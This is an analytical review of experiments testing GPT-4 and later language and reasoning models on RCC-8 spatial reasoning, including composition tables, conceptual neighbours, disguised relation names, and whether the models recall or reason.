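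The check works even better in the third experiment. The 56 judgements form 28 pairs, with one judgement for each direction of a possible link. GPT-4 gave the same answer in both directions for 23 pairs, and all of those answers were right. In each of the other five pairs, the answers conflict and one of them is wrong, which accounts for all five errors. Comparing the answers would have flagged every pair with an error and no others, but it would not have shown which answer was wrong.

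Language models can show a similar one-way pattern, called the "reversal curse", when recalling facts. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) gives an example in which GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but when asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was, it replied that it didn't have that information.

A model may fail in this way even if it has learned the idea of an inverse. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, trained small language models from scratch on invented family relationships. With enough examples, the models learned how "father" and "son" are related and applied this to people who had not appeared in training. They still did much worse when a question required the names in the opposite order from the training text. Diffusion models, which don't have to write from left to right, did not have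 this weakness, so Zhu and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to word order.

This resembles GPT-4's mistake of correctly describing z as inside x and then giving the wrong label, but the reversal curse concerns facts that a model learned in training. Cohn supplied the definitions and the facts in the conversation, so GPT-4 didn't need to remember which region was inside which.

Cohn also didn't ask GPT-4 to compare its answers, so his experiments can't show whether it would have detected the contradictions. Results for a later OpenAI model suggest it might not have. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) reports a test with 380 sets of contradictory statements about places on an imaginary map. GPT-4o detected the contradiction only 15% of the time, even though it was given all the statements together, while the reasoning model o4-mini detected it 99% of the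 time.

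## The same questions with disguised names and newer models

To check whether GPT-4 was recalling the literature, Cohn repeated each experiment with an X in front of every relation name, so that DC became XDC. He also left out the sentence saying that the relations belonged to RCC-8. The rest of the prompt, including the definitions, stayed the same.

| Experiment | Standard names | Disguised names |
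|---|---|---|
| Composition: correct judgements (of 392) | 282 (71.94%) | 263 (67.09%) |
| Preferred relation: matches with the human favourite (of 49) | 20 | 24 |
| Preferred relation: impossible choices (of 49) | 8 | 3 |
| Continuous change: correct judgements (of 56) | 51 | 50 |

GPT-4 did slightly worse on composition, better on preferred relations and about the same on continuous change. Cohn couldn't tell whether the disguise or chance had lowered the composition score.

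The score may not even have fallen. As with the standard names, the counts in the caption to the disguised table don't add up to 178. The caption gives 95 relations correctly included and 72 missed, which makes 167. If the counts of missed relations are right in both captions, GPT-4 scored 282 with the standard names and 263 with the disguised ones. If the counts of correctly included relations are right instead, it scored 238 and 252, and so did better with the disguised names.

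### What changed in the other two experiments

The two runs differ in only eight of the 49 preferred relations, and five of those changes replaced an impossible relation with a possible one. In all five, GPT-4 had earlier named the inverse of a possible answer. For TPPi followed by TPPi, for example, it now correctly chose TPPi. It also pointed out in nine cells that only one relation was possible, which it had never done with the standard names.

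GPT-4 gave the same wrong answers as before in the three impossible choices that remained. In these it had misjudged the arrangement, for example by placing a neighbour of Hesse outside Germany. With the disguised names, its labelling was better, but it showed no better grasp of these three arrangements.

An X has no obvious way of helping a model tell a relation from its inverse, and Cohn had no explanation. Chance is a reasonable explanation, because the five errors were probably not independent. GPT-4's earlier answers were part of the conversation, so using TPPi correctly once may have made it more likely to do so again. The higher number of matches with people also means little, because three of the eight changed answers are in cells with only one possible relation, which the human study left out. Cohn's categories for this run also add up to 52 cells instead of 49.

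In the experiment on continuous change, GPT-4 made six errors with the disguised names and five with the standard ones. Only one error occurred in both versions, where it wrongly allowed a direct change from PO to DC. With the disguised names, it correctly listed all five neighbours of EQ, including the two it had missed with the standard names. But it left EQ out of the neighbours of PO, TPP and TPPi, and wrongly added EC to those of TPP and TPPi. All six errors again conflict with its answers for the reverse changes. GPT-4 gave entirely correct answers for five of the eight relations with the disguised names and four with the standard ones.

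### Why the disguise settled little

A comparison like this can separate reasoning from recall only if the disguise blocks recall without making the task harder in other ways. The X probably didn't block much recall. When Cohn mistyped one of the disguised names, GPT-4 suggested the one he had meant, so it could evidently break the names into their parts. The definitions also remained, and a model trained on the literature might have recognised RCC-8 from them alone.

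Cohn gave two possible explanations for the similar scores on continuous change. Either disguising the names was "not very effective", or GPT-4's training had made little difference and the model was reasoning from first principles, with some mistakes. One run of each version isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Cohn thought the composition scores suggested "a reasonable facility" for such computations, and that GPT-4 sometimes did some interesting spatial reasoning. But it often failed, sometimes through elementary mistakes, and it could reason correctly about a relation but not its inverse. He wrote that better prompts or further training might help, but that the randomness of language models made them unlikely to equal logical reasoning. He expected them to keep struggling with more complex spatial reasoning "at least for the foreseeable future".

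### Six models and invented words

In 2024, Cohn and Blackwell repeated the experiments with six models, including GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used a stronger disguise, replacing the relation names with invented words, and asked each question 30 times, so chance affected the results much less.

All six models did worse on composition with the invented words. The mean Jaccard index, which measures the overlap between the model's set of relations and the correct one, fell from 0.50 to 0.45 for GPT-4 Turbo and from 0.69 to 0.58 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the six. If the disguise had no effect and each model's score were equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of all six falling would be 1 in 64.

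The drops are large compared with the models' original lead over a fixed answer. Answering "all eight" to every question would score 0.45, so GPT-4 Turbo lost its whole lead, and Claude's shrank by almost half, from 0.24 to 0.13.

But the falls combine the loss of any recalled answers with the extra difficulty of the new names, so they don't show that the models had been reciting the table. The standard names show that some relations are connected, as with TPP and its inverse TPPi, and the invented names don't. A person who had never read a paper on RCC-8 would probably also make more mistakes with invented names, because they would have to keep checking the definitions.

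Cohn and Blackwell also found that the models favoured TPP and NTPP over their inverses, although all four relations appear equally often in the correct table. GPT-4's avoidance of TPPi and NTPPi in the 2023 run with standard names may therefore not have been chance. Cohn and Blackwell repeated the forecast that language models would continue to struggle.

### Reasoning models

Later models did far better. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Reason about Spatial Relations?*, Gardelakos, Kyriakopoulos and colleagues (2025) tested seven models that reason at length before answering. They asked for all 64 cells of the composition table, including those with EQ, and tested four of the models with both the standard and the disguised names.

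| Model | Standard names (mean Jaccard index, %) | Disguised names (mean Jaccard index, %) |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 99.57 | 99.41 |
| grok-3-mini (xAI) | 98.21 | 98.68 |
| deepseek-r1 (DeepSeek) | 97.25 | 93.71 |
| gemini-2.5-flash (Google) | 88.55 | 97.21 |

With the standard names, o3 lost less than one full answer's worth of credit across 192 answers. The 15 cells with EQ make this test slightly easier than the one from 2024, but they explain little of the improvement. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet had answered all 15 correctly, its score would have risen only from 0.69 to about 0.76.

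Disguising the names made almost no difference to the scores of o3 or grok-3-mini. Gemini-2.5-flash scored much higher with the disguised names. With the standard names, it sometimes reached its output limit before giving an answer, and an empty answer scored zero, so the gap was unrelated to its knowledge of RCC-8.

Gardelakos and colleagues infer from the nearly equal scores that these models' training had covered RCC-8. It probably had, given how large the literature is, but the scores aren't evidence for it. A model that relied on the standard names to recall the table should do worse without them, whereas one that reasoned from the definitions should do equally well with any names, because the definitions stay the same. Equal scores could also come from recall if a model recognised RCC-8 from its definitions, remembered the table and translated it into the new names. The scores can't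 distinguish this from reasoning.

When Gardelakos and colleagues disguised the relations for compass directions, o3's score fell from 99.66% to 62.56%. It did much better with RCC-8, perhaps because it already knew RCC-8 and wasn't relying only on the definitions. But they attribute the fall to a lack of background information in the disguised prompt, so o3 may have had less to reason from with compass directions.

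A more useful test would keep the names and remove the definitions, so the model has to supply the meanings itself. Gardelakos and colleagues tried this with compass directions, where o3 scored only 21.27%, but decided not to try it with RCC-8. Cohn and Blackwell later tried it with RCC-8 on another model.

### The order of difficulty reverses

Cohn and Blackwell published *QSTRBench*, their benchmark of nine spatial and temporal calculi, in 2026. Its RCC-8 part has 80 questions: 64 compositions, eight inverses and eight questions about conceptual neighbours. An answer counts only if it is exactly right. GPT-5 did best on this part, with 74, 75 and 77 correct answers in three runs.

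The same strict standard gives a direct, if rough, comparison with GPT-4's run with standard names in 2023.

| Entirely correct answers | GPT-4, one run | GPT-5, three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Composition | 11 of 49 (22%) | 191 of 192 (99.5%) |
| Conceptual neighbours | 4 of 8 (50%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

Composition was the harder task for GPT-4, but GPT-5 made almost no errors on it. Thirteen of GPT-5's 14 errors were on questions about neighbours, where it did no better than GPT-4. The numbers are small and the prompts differ, so neighbour reasoning may still have improved, but the results show no gain like the one in composition.

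In nine of the 13 neighbour errors, GPT-5 wrongly included or omitted EQ. When set to reason at length, GPT-5.2, a later model, left EQ out of the neighbours of PO every time. GPT-4 made the same omission in its disguised run. PO can in fact change directly to EQ. If one coin slides over another of the same size, they partly overlap until they coincide.

The different kinds of question may partly explain the gap. The definitions fully determine the answer to a composition question, so a model can test each relation in turn. The answer to a neighbour question also depends on what counts as continuous change, and published networks differ slightly. For PO, GPT-5.2's answer matches the nine-intersection model, which has no link between overlap and equality. But GPT-5.2 left out the same link in RCC-5, a simpler calculus that ignores whether boundaries touch, so confusion between the two networks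 may not be the cause.

Cohn and Blackwell say that GPT-5's one composition error was to leave out TPPi as a possible result of TPPi followed by NTPP. This must be a misprint, because TPPi is impossible there. For example, TPPi holds between Germany and Bavaria. If Bavaria lies inside a region z without touching z's boundary (NTPP), z must include some of Austria, so z can't be part of Germany, which rules out TPPi.

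EQ also caused errors in composition, though mostly for other models. Cohn had skipped the cells with EQ in 2023 because he considered them trivial, but in *QSTRBench* only Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, Grok 4 and GPT-5.2 got every composition with equality right across the nine calculi. GPT-5 got at least one wrong, but not in RCC-8, where its only composition error didn't involve EQ.

The benchmark results also suggest that the improvement came largely from longer reasoning. GPT-5 wrote an average of 4,149 tokens (words or pieces of words) per question and answered about 90% of the whole benchmark correctly. Its successor, GPT-5.1, averaged only 24 tokens and scored 22%. Both models had presumably learned from much the same literature, and reciting a remembered table shouldn't take thousands of tokens. Inverse relations still seem to need more reasoning. On RCC-8 questions, GPT-5.2 averaged 1,267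 reasoning tokens when TPPi was involved, 1,053 for TPP and 132 for EQ, though the amounts varied widely.

### Taking away names and definitions

Cohn and Blackwell tested OpenAI's o1 on RCC-8 questions that they varied much more than Cohn had. In one version, they replaced the relation names with seven-letter words generated from letter patterns in *Pride and Prejudice*, so that DC became "asharge" and TPP became "mustide". With the definitions still in ordinary English, the new names made little difference to o1's accuracy, though it made different mistakes.

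In the version without definitions, the prompt named RCC-8 and used the standard abbreviations but didn't explain them. o1 still answered 81% of the questions correctly, about as many as with definitions. It must have recalled what the relations mean, since nobody could work that out from an abbreviation like "NTPP" alone. It could then have worked out the answers from those meanings, or it could have remembered the table.

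In another version, Cohn and Blackwell kept the familiar names but gave them the wrong meanings. They exchanged EQ with EC, DC with PO, TPP with NTPPi, and TPPi with NTPP, and no longer mentioned RCC-8. A model that ignored the new definitions and recited the standard answers would get only 10 of the 80 questions right. These are the eight questions about inverses, whose answers the exchange leaves unchanged, and the two compositions DC followed by DC and PO followed by PO, where all eight relations are possible under either meaning. o1 scored 80%, so it was not reciting answers by name. It might still have recognised the definitions and translated a remembered table, but even that would require it to consistently follow the prompt's definitions over the ones it learned in training.

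The hardest version used invented names and replaced the verbal definitions with rows of letters. In these diagrams, X marks space occupied only by region x, Y marks space occupied only by y, and B marks space occupied by both. For example, PO is XXBBYY. o1's accuracy fell to 53% on this version, but it did about as well as usual when either the standard names or the verbal definitions were kept. This is the best evidence in these tests that o1 relied partly on what it had learned about RCC-8.

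Some of that loss may instead come from the diagrams, which show regions as stretches of a line. A line allows fewer arrangements than a map. If x and z are both EC to y, they can partly overlap on a map, as in the earlier example of Austria and the part of the Alps outside Germany. On a line, two unbroken stretches that touch y at the same end can't partly overlap, because one must contain the other. A model that took the diagrams literally would leave out PO and lose the mark despite reasoning correctly, so o1's 53% could understate its ability to reason from unfamiliar descriptions.

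### Diagrams, harder calculi and later models

In 2023, Cohn suggested testing models that could draw. In *RCC-8 as a Benchmark for Diagrammatic Reasoning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2026), Blackwell and Cohn found that the best language models answered composition questions "remarkably well", but saw little evidence that telling them to reason with diagrams helped. Models that interpret images had trouble when two regions touched exactly, the detail that separates TPP from NTPP and EC from DC. They recognised squares and circles more easily than triangles or irregular shapes. Image and video generators struggled to draw the relations accurately unless they produced SVG, a format that describes shapes in code.

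Cohn's forecast fared badly on the composition table, the task he had tested most thoroughly. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, 19 months after his paper, filled in the table almost perfectly. The forecast held up better for more complex calculi such as RCC-22, which divides DC and EC into finer relations according to whether one region lies in a hollow of the other. Grok 4, the best model on RCC-22 in *QSTRBench*, got 415 of 528 questions right, or 79%.

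The newest model in that benchmark, GPT-5.2, dates from December 2025. The closest evidence for later models comes from *Measuring Spatial Intelligence in LLMs*, a broader test of 80 questions by Snap, which makes Snapchat. Nine of the 16 models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, answered every relational and topological reasoning question correctly. This is consistent with the progress on RCC-8 composition, but Snap did not test RCC-8 itself, so its results can't show whether newer models still struggle with neighbouring relations.
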